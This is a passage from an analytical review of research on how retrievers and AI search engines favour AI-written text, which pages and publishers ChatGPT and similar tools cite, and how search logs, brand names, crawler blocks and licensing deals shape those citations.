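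They therefore used authorship as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause but has no other route to the outcome. The first step predicts a document's perplexity from its authorship alone, and the second estimates how the score changes with this predicted perplexity. Because authorship has only two values, the result is a ratio of two differences:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{average score of AI text} - \text{average score of human text}}{\text{average perplexity of AI text} - \text{average perplexity of human text}}$$

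$\beta$ was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 combinations of six retrievers and three datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that low perplexity causes higher scores.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that AI authorship affects the score only through perplexity. Suppose a retriever favors AI rewrites because they are shorter. The numerator would be positive and the denominator negative, so $\beta$ would be negative, as it would be if perplexity were the cause. The calculation therefore can't distinguish perplexity from any other feature that AI text tends to have.

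Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why perplexity would matter. Many retrievers start as language models that learned to fill in missing words, and developers then train them for retrieval. Under certain assumptions, the slopes (gradients) of the two training losses are related by

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{retrieval}}}{\partial e} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{language}}}{\partial e}$$

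where $e$ contains the embeddings of the document's words, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and every entry of $K$ is positive. A change to the document that makes each word more predictable would then also raise its relevance score, at least for small changes. If this is right, AI-text preference is inherent in retrievers built from language models, and it should get worse as they get better at modeling language.

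The assumptions are strong, though. A relevant document's embedding has to point in exactly the same direction as the question's, and training for retrieval must not disturb the link between the embeddings and the model's word predictions. The second assumption is doubtful because retrieval training is meant to change the embeddings.

Wang and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of perplexity from each score. For a retriever called TAS-B, this reduced the preference for AI text on a set of web questions from −49% to −10%. For one based on BERT, an early language model, it turned a slight preference for AI text on scientific papers (−3%) into a strong one for human text (+29%). The correction doesn't provide much evidence about the cause, because penalizing any feature common in AI text would lower the ranking of AI text, whatever made the retriever favor it.

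### Before and after training

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) noticed that the retrievers they reproduced from the original study had all been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people marked which passages were relevant to each search question. The preference for AI-written text could have come from this dataset rather than from the type of model, so they tested four retrievers before any training on human relevance judgments and again after training on different data.

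The table shows the Relative Δ for the top result, in percent. Positive numbers mean a preference for human text. In the last two columns, the retriever was trained on either the human passages or their AI rewrites from the same dataset it was tested on.

| Retriever | Test | Before | After MS MARCO | After human version | After AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
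| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All | SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All | NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

The "before" column is strong evidence against the idea that all neural retrievers inherently favor AI text. Contriever favored human text on both datasets, AugTriever TQGen+ favored AI text on both, and the other two retrievers each favored human text on one dataset and AI text on the other.

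After training on MS MARCO, the retrievers favored AI text in seven of the eight cases. Xion and Nejdl say that this training consistently shifts rankings toward AI text, but that happened in only five cases. In the other three, the retrievers favored AI text less than before. Some results also depend on very few queries. After MS MARCO training, AugTriever TQGen+ put the human version first for about 9 of the 300 SciFact claims and the AI version first for about 20. It had performed far better before the training, which seems to have damaged it. Contriever's reversal is more convincing because Contriever found a correct passage much more often.

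Training on the human version of NQ320K, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, left all four retrievers favoring human text. Training on SciFact had no consistent effect. With NQ320K, the retrievers were trained and tested on the same collection, so they may have learned to recognize and favor the exact passages they had already seen. This would also explain why Contriever switched to favoring AI text when it trained on the AI versions.

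Xion and Nejdl then tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. They attached a word-predicting layer to each trained retriever's encoder and used it to measure the perplexity of the human and AI versions of each relevant passage. If low perplexity raises retrieval scores, the lower-perplexity version should usually score higher. Across the models and datasets, it did so about half the time or less. For Contriever on SciFact, the lower-perplexity version scored higher in 42.2% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after, although the trained version of Contriever clearly favored AI text.

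This is evidence against perplexity as the main cause, but the measurement may be unreliable. The added layer came from an ordinary language model and may not predict words well from embeddings that retrieval training has changed. Such errors would push the agreement toward 50% even if perplexity mattered.

### What the training data rewards

Huang, Bi and colleagues offer an explanation for why training on MS MARCO has this effect. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets from Cocktail and measured which kind of text filled the top five places:

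$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

Here, $x_i$ is +1 if the text in place $i$ is human-written and −1 if it is AI-written. Places nearer the top count more. If AI texts take the first two places and human texts the next three, $\Delta$ is −0.11, which indicates a slight preference for AI text.

Five of the retrievers had been trained mainly on human relevance judgments, and they favored AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. The other eight had mixed preferences. One of them, BCE, favored human text on 12 of the 14 datasets. When the researchers trained three of the eight on MS MARCO, preferences shifted toward AI text in 34 of 42 combinations. Like Xion and Nejdl's results, this suggests that the preference depends heavily on training.

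The proposed cause is a difference in style between relevant and irrelevant training passages. For each question, the retriever learns to score a relevant passage, called the positive, above other passages. In MS MARCO, positives have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by 0.21 standard deviations, and slightly rarer words, by 0.05. AI rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways, by 0.27 and 0.15. A retriever that learns to favor the style of positives would therefore also favor AI text. In this account, low perplexity is one sign of that style, and retrievers have no built-in reason to favor it.

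The mathematics shows how style can enter the score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the standard training method leads to the score

$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(M \mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(M \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(A \mid q, M)}{p_{\text{neg}}(A \mid q, M)} + C(q)$$

where $M$ is the document's meaning, $A$ is its style, and $p_{\text{pos}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$ are how common these are among positives and negatives. $C(q)$ is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The first term rewards the right content. The second is zero if positives and negatives with the same content have the same style. But suppose 60% of such positives are polished, compared with 40% of the negatives. A polished passage then gains $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ and an unpolished one loses the same amount, even if they contain the same information.

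So a retriever can learn to use style even if its architecture has no flaw. But this argument holds only if positive and negative passages differ in style when their content is the same. The MS MARCO comparison covered passages on different subjects, so the relevant ones might be more predictable partly because of what they are about.

Huang, Bi and colleagues also looked for this shortcut in the embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of each human passage from that of its AI rewrite and averaged the differences to get the typical direction from human to AI text. They did the same with negatives and positives from MS MARCO to get the direction from irrelevant to relevant text. They calculated the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For embeddings of 768 numbers, two random directions almost never have a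 cosine above 0.11.

Most datasets exceeded this threshold, but a few were near or below it. Embeddings are not spread out randomly, so the researchers ran a second check on one retriever, DRAGON. They randomly swapped the human and AI labels within pairs, and in 1,000 repetitions the alignment was never as strong as with the real labels. The retriever therefore represents being AI-written and being relevant in partly similar ways. These embeddings came from a retriever that had already been trained. Repeating the test before and after MS MARCO training would show whether that training created the overlap.

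Removing the human-to-AI direction from the embeddings reduced the average preference by 32% to 87%, depending on the retriever. Like the perplexity correction, this would probably work whatever caused the preference.

A better test changes only the negatives used in training. The researchers trained retrievers on MS MARCO in four ways:

| Negatives | Average Δ | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other questions, taken from the same training batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
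| Those passages plus a hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only a hard negative | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Similar-looking passages that are relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |

A hard negative is a passage that search software rates as relevant but nobody marked as relevant. The first and last methods draw positives and negatives from the same pool of relevant passages, so the positives and negatives should be similar in style. These two methods produced the weakest preference for AI text. The last one matters most because its negatives also look relevant to the question. The preference therefore seems to come from the source of the negatives rather than their similarity to the question.

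The averages overstate the improvement because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. The average size of the preference, ignoring direction, fell from 0.099 with the standard method to 0.050 with the first one. Even so, this is the best evidence that training data causes much of the preference. Huang, Bi and colleagues describe training data as a likely contributor and don't claim it is the only cause.

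Contrary to Xion and Nejdl's result, a public retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, favored AI text on all 14 datasets, with an average Δ of −0.263. The two experiments used different models, different versions of the data, and possibly different kinds of negatives. Knowing the training dataset is therefore not enough to predict which kind of text a retriever will favor.

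### Rerankers

A retriever encodes the question and document separately, while a reranker usually processes them together, which lets it assess more closely whether the document answers the question. Dai, Zhou and colleagues found that neural rerankers also favored AI text, so processing the two together doesn't remove the preference by itself.

The prompt seems to affect whether language models used as rerankers favor AI-written text. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) compared passages written by people, GPT and Llama, and counted only those with correct answers. Models tended to favor AI-written passages when asked simply to evaluate them. When the prompt emphasized how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT showed no significant preference on either of two datasets, but one model still strongly favored its own passages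 on Natural Questions.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model judge the relevance of human documents and their AI rewrites, and found no strong preference for the rewrites. The experiment tested only one combination of judge and rewriter, and did not settle whether a preference appears when AI rankers, AI text and AI judges interact.

Language models may therefore behave differently from dense retrievers if they have a clear standard to apply, but the evidence is limited and the tested models are old. A fair reranker would only partly fix the problem, because it can move human-written pages up the list but can't recover any that the retriever left out.

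### What else a rewrite changes

The paired test assumes that a rewrite changes only the style. Rewriting does seem to preserve meaning well. Wang and colleagues showed human judges 360 sets, each with a question, a human-written document and its AI rewrite, without saying which document was which. By majority vote, the judges found the two documents equally relevant in all but four sets, and preferred the AI version in those four. However, two equally relevant documents can still differ in details that affect a retriever.

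Length is a bigger problem because neural retrievers tend to favor short passages, and Cocktail's rewrites are shorter than the originals in all but one of its collections, typically by 5 to 20%. Huang, Bi and colleagues therefore made new rewrites that were 3 to 45% longer than the originals. The five retrievers trained on relevance judgments still favored AI text in 64 of 70 cases, but only about half of the 70 results showed a statistically significant preference for it. The average Δ shrank from about −0.10 to −0.05. Length could therefore explain a large part of the original effect, but its exact share is unclear because the new rewrites reversed the length difference instead of removing it, and a different model wrote them.

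Rewrites also use slightly rarer words, which can make a passage more specific and a better match for some questions. They may also put the answer earlier, which could help them because of the position bias that Yu and colleagues found in retrievers.

The existing tests measure the effect of having a language model rewrite a passage, including everything the rewrite changes, but they lack a control in which a person rewrites it. If a good editor shortened and polished the same passages and the retrievers favored those versions just as much, the retrievers would prefer edited prose, whoever wrote it. Most of the tests used Llama 2, a very old model whose style may differ from that of current AI-written pages. Rewrites by the newer Qwen3-32B also ranked above the human originals in nearly every case that Huang, Bi and colleagues tested, so the effect isn't limited to Llama 2.

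### AI-written pages in live search

AI search engines cite many AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a tool for detecting AI text, classified about 16% of these as AI-written.

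The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages in the audit, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate assumes that all 105 articles were AI-written, which Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm.

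Pangram flagged as AI-written 1,614 of the 6,007 pages that Copilot cited (27%), but only 765 of the 10,453 that ChatGPT cited (7%). The percentages are minimums, because the totals include pages whose text the researchers could not extract. Both engines answered the same questions, so the questions can't explain the gap, but the engines may have searched different indexes.

None of these shares shows that an engine favors AI text, because the researchers collected only the pages that were cited. To detect a preference, they would also need to know how many of the available pages were AI-written. If that share is $b$, the odds that a cited page is AI-written, divided by the odds for an available page, are

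$$\frac{0.16 / 0.84}{b / (1-b)}$$

If 5% of the available pages were AI-written, this ratio would be 3.6, and AI-written pages would be overrepresented. If 16% were, it would be 1, and the engines would be citing them in proportion. At 30%, it would be 0.44, and AI-written pages would be underrepresented despite making up 16% of citations.

Even a ratio well above 1 wouldn't show that the engine cited pages because AI wrote them. AI-written pages may answer narrow questions that no human-written page covers, or their owners may put more effort into optimizing them for search. A tester would need to compare the cited pages with similar pages that the search returned but the engine did not cite, and to know which pages the search left out.

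## Replaying ChatGPT's searches to separate retrieval from selection

Search logs can show whether an uncited page was missing from the search results or whether the model saw it and cited something else. According to OpenAI, the web search tool in its developer API can report the model's search queries, every URL the model consulted, and which ones it cited.

Chen and Koudas combined these records with 158,099 answers, which they collected by sending commercial questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity every day for 90 days between June and September 2026. The questions included 651 about home internet service in the US and 55 about a niche type of business software. They then replayed the questions 13 more times on the OpenAI and Google models by early October and recorded the searches. They use "ChatGPT" to mean GPT-5.4 nano with OpenAI's search tool, not the ChatGPT app.

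In the replay, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. This was true of all 22,315 citations in answers about home internet and all 2,107 in answers about software. The probability of a citation is therefore the product of two others:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the search returns a page from site A in 60% of runs, and the model cites it in 20% of those. The search returns a page from site B in only 15% of runs, but the model cites it in 40% of those. A then gets a citation in 12% of runs and B in 6%. A's lead comes entirely from retrieval, because the model is twice as likely to cite B's page as A's once the search has returned it.

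Retrieval always came first, which is unsurprising because OpenAI's tool takes its citations from the search results. The finding also depends on a complete log. In spring 2025, about 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from OpenAI's search logs, and the logs listed hardly any uncited pages. Perplexity's logs from the same period typically listed about ten pages per answer, half of them uncited. OpenAI was probably leaving out pages its model had read. The lists in the replay averaged 26 pages for every three citations, so they seem much more complete, but outsiders can't check whether they include everything.

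### Comparing pages of the same website

Before examining the searches, Chen and Koudas looked for an explanation in the pages. Companies that sell advice on AI visibility often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box or structured data, which labels a page's content for machines. Pages with these features get more citations, but the websites that use them most might be cited more for other reasons.

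Suppose two sites have 100 pages each. Every page on the first gets 40 citations and every page on the second gets 10, whether or not the page has an FAQ block. The first site has FAQ blocks on 43 pages and the second on 23, matching the shares that Chen and Koudas found in the most-cited and least-cited quarters of websites. Pages with a block then average 29.5 citations and pages without one average 22.8. FAQ blocks appear to raise citations by 30%, although they have no effect on either site.

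To avoid this, the researchers compared each page only with other pages of the same website:

$$y_{pw} = \alpha_w + \mathbf{x}_{pw}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \varepsilon_{pw}, \qquad y_{pw} = \log_2(1 + c_{pw})$$

Here, $c_{pw}$ is the number of citations that page $p$ on website $w$ received, $\mathbf{x}_{pw}$ contains the page's properties, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ contains their estimated effects. The term $\alpha_w$ accounts for everything that a website's pages share, such as a famous name. The table shows the estimated difference in citations with and without this term.

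| Page property | Across websites | Within websites |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences across websites are statistically significant, and none of those within websites are.

Within websites, pages that better matched the questions did get more citations. A page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to one of the questions got 15.5% more citations, and one with a closer title got 14.1% more. Both results passed all five of the researchers' robustness tests.

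The comparison would miss any benefit of FAQ blocks to a whole site's standing, because $\alpha_w$ would absorb it. The main analysis also included only pages with at least two citations, so it provides little evidence on whether an FAQ block helps a page get its first. Pages of the same site can still differ in unmeasured ways. For example, a company might add FAQ blocks to the pages that were doing badly.

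### What the search returned and what the model cited

Together, the page properties accounted for only 3.4% of the variation between pages of the same website. Chance can't explain most of the rest, because a page's citations on odd days correlated at 0.82 with its citations on even days, which implies that only about 10% of the variation in the 90-day counts was day-to-day noise. The replay shows that the search was much of the reason the models kept returning to certain pages.

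ChatGPT mostly cited pages near the top of its search results. It cited only 3.5% of the pages ranked 11th to 20th. Chen and Koudas measured how well a page's rank predicts whether the model will cite it, on a scale where 0 means no better than picking from the list at random and 1 means perfect prediction. Rank alone scored 0.27. Adding all the page properties and the page's match to the question and the queries raised the score only to 0.33. The experiment with shuffled sources showed that rank matters partly because the model favors whichever page comes first in the list.

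The model still cited some types of page more often than others at the same rank. The odds of a citation were 1.7 times as high for pages on the internet providers' own websites and 0.3 times as high for Reddit threads.

This helps explain why Reddit received 13.1% of Gemini's citations but only 2.2% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's search often returned Reddit threads, so at least part of the shortfall arose when the model selected which results to cite. Appearing in more search results would probably gain Reddit fewer citations than it would gain a site that the model cites readily.

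A model can also cite a source that contributes little to its answer. Huang and colleagues split AI answers into single statements and estimated how strongly each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums scored 22 points below the average for pages cited in the same answer. The method scores each page by its best-matching passage, which favors long pages, so short forum threads may have scored too low. But if the result is right, citation counts overstate how much these sites contribute to the answers.

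### What it means that retrieval explains 32%

To compare retrieval with page properties, Chen and Koudas reduced the replay to two numbers for each page: how often ChatGPT's search returned it and how often it was in the top five. They then used these numbers to predict how many citations the page had received from ChatGPT over the 90 days, relative to other pages of the same website. The share of variation explained is

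$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_{pw} - \hat{y}_{pw})^2}{\sum (y_{pw} - \bar{y}_w)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_{pw}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}_w$ is the website's average. It was 32% for retrieval (95% interval 24 to 42%) and 2.8% for all the page properties together. When the researchers shuffled the retrieval numbers among the pages of each website, the share fell to 0.05%.

The 32% means that predictions from the retrieval numbers have squared errors 32% smaller than guessing each website's average. It doesn't mean that retrieval caused 32% of the citations. If the search returned every page of a website equally often, retrieval would explain none of the differences in citations between those pages. But removing a page from the search results would still end its citations, because ChatGPT cites only what it retrieves.

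Pages that matched ChatGPT's queries in meaning tended to rank higher, so the 32% includes some of the influence of content, and the 32% and the 2.8% are not the shares of two separate causes. A page's quality, which nobody measured, could also raise its rank and make the model more likely to cite it. In that case, part of the 32% attributed to retrieval would come from the effect of quality on selection.

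On the other hand, the figure may be too low because most of the replay took place after the collection had ended. The replay explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days of the collection but only 14% in those from the first two weeks, because the search results had changed in the meantime.

A counterfactual test would change what the search returns. OpenAI's tool lets a developer block up to 100 domains, so a tester could ask the same questions with and without a site in the results and see which other sites are cited in its place. Unlike a share of variation, this would measure the effect of removing the site.

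### ChatGPT retrieved different pages from Google and Bing

A page's Google ranking is a poor substitute for its place in ChatGPT's search. Chen and Koudas sent ChatGPT's own queries to Google and Bing within a day or two. Of the pages that ChatGPT had retrieved for an answer, 97% did not appear in Google's top 50 results for any of that answer's queries, and 99% did not appear in Bing's top 30. The wording of the queries can't explain the gap, because all three search systems received the same queries.

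The websites overlapped more than the pages did. About half of ChatGPT's pages came from sites that appeared in Google's top 50, usually with a different page. Even though Gemini uses Google Search to find its sources, 93% of the pages it cited were missing from the top 50 results in the public version of Google.

Earlier in 2026, *Navigating the Shift*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, also found little overlap. It compared the domains each system cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services. On average, GPT-4o and Google shared 4% of their combined domains, and Perplexity and Google shared 15%. Huang and colleagues' figure of about a quarter is higher because they compared the most-cited domains across all questions, so Wikipedia would count as shared if two systems both cited it often, even for different questions.

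If a newspaper ranks first on Google but ChatGPT never cites it, that is weak evidence that the model rejected it, because the model may never have received its articles. The retrieval backend can also differ between products that use the same model. For example, Microsoft uses Bing for web search when it offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service.

### How the model's prior gets into the search

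The search results depend on the queries, which the model writes. ChatGPT typically turned a question into about four short queries that kept only 43% of the question's words. It added a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28% of its queries, compared with only 5% for Gemini.

To find out where these brands came from, Chen and Koudas turned search off and asked each model which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. These answers measure the model's prior. ChatGPT wrote a brand into its queries 67% of the time when the brand was in its prior for that question, compared with 11% otherwise.

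A search query that names a brand is likely to return the brand's own site. Tannenbaum's data fits this. The questions in it didn't name the brand he was tracking, and OpenAI's model named the brand in its search queries in only 187 of 17,480 runs. It cited the brand's site in 68% of those runs, compared with 10% of the others.

Websites in ChatGPT's prior, meaning those it had named without searching, also ranked higher in its search results, and they had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as other websites at the same rank. They received 47% of its citations. Some overlap would occur anyway because big websites are relevant to many questions, but when the researchers used the prior for a different question, the share was 25%.

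These are associations too. A brand that suits the question is more likely to be in both the prior and the queries, and ChatGPT sometimes picked up a brand from one round of results and searched for it in the next. In the business-software market, where the model knew few of the vendors, it added brands to only 3% of its queries. This is some further evidence, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

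In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether an initial belief can change what a model retrieves. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. The question, the documents and the search tool stayed the same, but in one condition the user's message included a wrong guess at the answer.

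With the wrong guess, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found evidence for the correct answer 55.5 percentage points less often, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did so 41 points less often. Their accuracy fell by 43.5 and 42 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 also became less accurate, by 15 to 22 points, but their searches found evidence for the correct answer about as often as before, so the guess must have lowered their accuracy after retrieval. The wrong guess barely affected three newer Claude models at either step.

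The experiment shows that a belief can change the search results through the queries alone, and that this happens in some models but not others. It doesn't measure the influence of a model's own prior, because the guess came from the user.

A skew that first appears in retrieval may still originate in the model. Suppose someone asks for the best internet provider and ChatGPT searches for reviews of Google Fiber. Even a neutral search engine would return pages about Google Fiber, and a tester who saw only those results might blame the index. To check, the tester could remove the brand from the recorded queries and run both versions through the same search engine. If the skew disappears when the brand is removed, the model's queries caused it, but if it remains, the index or the ranking is the more likely cause.

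### Hiding and reassigning brand names

Chen and Koudas also tested whether names affect the answer when the evidence is fixed. They built 60 sets of evidence, each with a real question, profiles of five products and one excerpt per product from an outside publisher. The models ranked the products without web search. The researchers showed or masked the brand names and the publisher names independently, giving four versions of each set. They showed every version in two orders and ran each order twice, for 1,920 answers across the OpenAI and Google models.

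The researchers measured how often each product made the top three. Showing the names can't raise this rate for every product, since there are always exactly three places. They therefore used the root mean square to measure the typical size of the change in either direction, and divided it by the change between two runs of the same prompt. A ratio of 1 would mean that showing the names changed the rates no more than running the prompt again.

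| Names shown | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Publishers | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Chen and Koudas conclude that brand names change the ranking while publisher names hardly do. The ratios make the publisher effect look smaller than it is, because they include the noise. If the noise is independent of the real effect $E$, their squares add up, so

$$E = \text{noise} \times \sqrt{\text{ratio}^2 - 1}$$

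For ChatGPT, this gives an effect of 1.8 times the noise for brand names and 0.8 times for publisher names. Publisher names have a little under half the effect of brand names for both ChatGPT and Gemini. The experiment measured how the models ranked products, not which publishers they cited, so it doesn't conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that agents select some sites over others.

Showing the brand names lowered Spectrum's rate of appearing in the top three of ChatGPT's answers by 33 percentage points and raised Google Fiber's by 12. Spectrum is mainly a cable company, and many of the questions were about fiber, so the model may have relied on its existing knowledge of the company instead of the profile.

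In another version, the researchers told the models that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information, then rotated the names among the profiles. The same profile reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. For Gemini, the largest gap was 18 points. Only the name changed, so it must have caused these differences, and using it can't have helped the user. The brands that did well in this test were mostly the ones that gained when the researchers revealed the real names (a correlation of 0.81).

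Brands also differ from pages because a model can name them from memory. In the collected answers, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that weren't in the question had no support from any cited page. Chen and colleagues found that 16% of the entries in GPT-4o's rankings appeared in none of the text it had retrieved. Changing the search results may therefore change which sites a model cites without changing which brands it recommends.

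### From the API to the ChatGPT app

Chen and Koudas acknowledge that the API may not behave like the consumer app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant, three times through the API and three times through the ChatGPT website. Only 4% of the pages cited by either version were cited by both. Much of this gap could be ordinary variation, since Chen and Koudas found that two API runs on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages. Still, given this result, it is risky to assume that a replay shows what the app retrieved.

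The app and the API can also differ in how often they cite sources. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews about mental health, and Perplexity's app cited sources in all but one of 380 answers. Its API cited nothing in 96% of the answers that Chen and Koudas collected. Part of the difference may come from counting, because Nguyen and colleagues recorded every source on the screen, while Chen and Koudas counted only links in the answer. A tester also can't confirm that the app and the API use the same model, since OpenAI, Google and Perplexity don't disclose which model serves users who haven't logged in.

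The questions were all commercial, in English and about the US market. The intended audience was organizations that use the researchers' monitoring platform. A model's prior probably matters less for questions with no well-known brands, as it did in the software market. The researchers couldn't replay Perplexity's searches, and Google's API doesn't provide a ranked list, so the results on rank apply only to OpenAI's model.

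That model is also small, and larger ones may need a more detailed breakdown. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it, which the API records as separate actions. A page can therefore appear in the search results but go unused because the model never opens it. In one of Xiao and Yu's tests, a document supporting a wrong answer came first in the results. Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the correct answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142.

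## Blocked publishers, licensing deals and changes of search index

For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, sent the same 100 AI-written news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and examined more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, even though it is the UK's most widely used news source. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, and Gemini did so in 53%. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of answers, and Google's AI Overviews did so in 52.5%.

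The gaps are too large to be due to chance. A source with a true citation rate of 5% would have less than a 1% chance of going uncited in 100 answers. Google produced overviews for only 61 of the queries, but even if it had answered the other 39 without citing the BBC, the BBC's citation rate would have been 32%.

At least four things could explain ChatGPT's choices:

- The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers.
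- The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which pays to use its journalism in ChatGPT.
- OpenAI's search index may hold more of the Guardian's pages, or rank them higher, for some other reason.
- The model may prefer the Guardian's name.

### Comparing the four tools

The block is the best-supported explanation for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" not to have their content used in its responses, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. OpenAI knows what its search excludes, so its statement is more direct evidence than any count of citations.

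Evidence from Google's two products supports the same conclusion. Tobitt (2026) explains in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that publishers could at the time opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but couldn't do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC was absent from Gemini but was the top news source in AI Overviews. If Google's index had lacked the BBC, or its models had avoided the name, AI Overviews should have cited it rarely too.

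Perplexity is the exception, because the BBC blocks its crawler as well. Perplexity says it respects such blocks but also works with outside companies that run their own crawlers. The effect of a block therefore depends on whether the deployer and its suppliers honor it. Blocks are common beyond the BBC. By the end of 2023, 79% of the most popular US news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute figures in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Plays Favorites With 20+ Publishers*.

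The evidence that the Guardian's deal caused its lead is weaker. A contract with OpenAI can't explain why Gemini cited the Guardian almost as often. OpenAI also described itself as the only major AI company to have partnerships with leading UK publishers. If that is right, the Guardian reached 53% on Gemini without a deal with Google, perhaps because its articles are free to read.

The deal could still have helped on ChatGPT. With 100 queries per tool, the 95% interval around the 5-point gap runs from about −9 to +19 points. More importantly, Gemini's results don't show how often ChatGPT would have cited the Guardian without the deal, since the two tools have different models and search systems. That rate might have been 30% of answers.

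The BBC's block may also have helped the Guardian, which came first on both tools that left out the BBC. The BBC came first on both tools that included it. If ChatGPT could use BBC articles, it would probably cite some of them where it now cites the Guardian. A tester who attributed the Guardian's whole lead to its contract would then overestimate the contract's effect.

### How to test each cause

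| Suspected cause | Test | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| BBC's block | Add BBC articles to the pages the model receives | The model cites them, and may cite the Guardian less |
| Guardian's deal | Compare its citations before and after the deal with those of similar outlets | Its rate rises more than theirs, and only on ChatGPT |
| Search index | Give the same model results from another index | The Guardian's lead shrinks |
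| Model's preference | Swap the outlets' names on the same articles | Citations follow the Guardian's name |

The comparison before and after a deal needs other outlets because citation rates change for many reasons. If $G$ is the Guardian's citation rate and $C$ is that of a similar outlet without a deal, the estimated effect is

$$(G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

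A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change for an outlet with a licensing deal and subtracts the change for an outlet without one. Suppose the Guardian signs a deal and rises from 40% to 58%, while an outlet without a deal rises from 20% to 28%. The estimate is 18 − 8 = 10 points. But the two outlets compete for citations, so the Guardian's deal may have reduced the other outlet's rise. If the other outlet would have reached 32% without the Guardian's deal, the general rise was 12 points and the deal added only 6.

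IPPR's data can't provide this estimate because IPPR began collecting answers eight months after the Guardian announced its deal in February 2025 (Waugh, 2025, *Former Guardian blogger alarmed that work included in OpenAI deal*).

A publisher opting out on a known date would be a simpler natural experiment. In January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews without leaving Google Search, which would make such a test possible there.

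### Licensed and unlicensed publishers

OtterlyAI, which sells monitoring of AI search, and PressRanger, which sells tools for pitching journalists, have compared publishers with and without licensing deals. Their *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 deals. On ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal.

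OpenAI has mostly signed prominent English-language outlets, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, points out. They may have had more citations before they signed. The other AI products offer a way to check, because a deal with OpenAI shouldn't directly affect what Perplexity or Claude cites. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed ones on ChatGPT, and 45% more on average elsewhere. The ratio is

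$$\frac{1 + 1.12}{1 + 0.45} \approx 1.46$$

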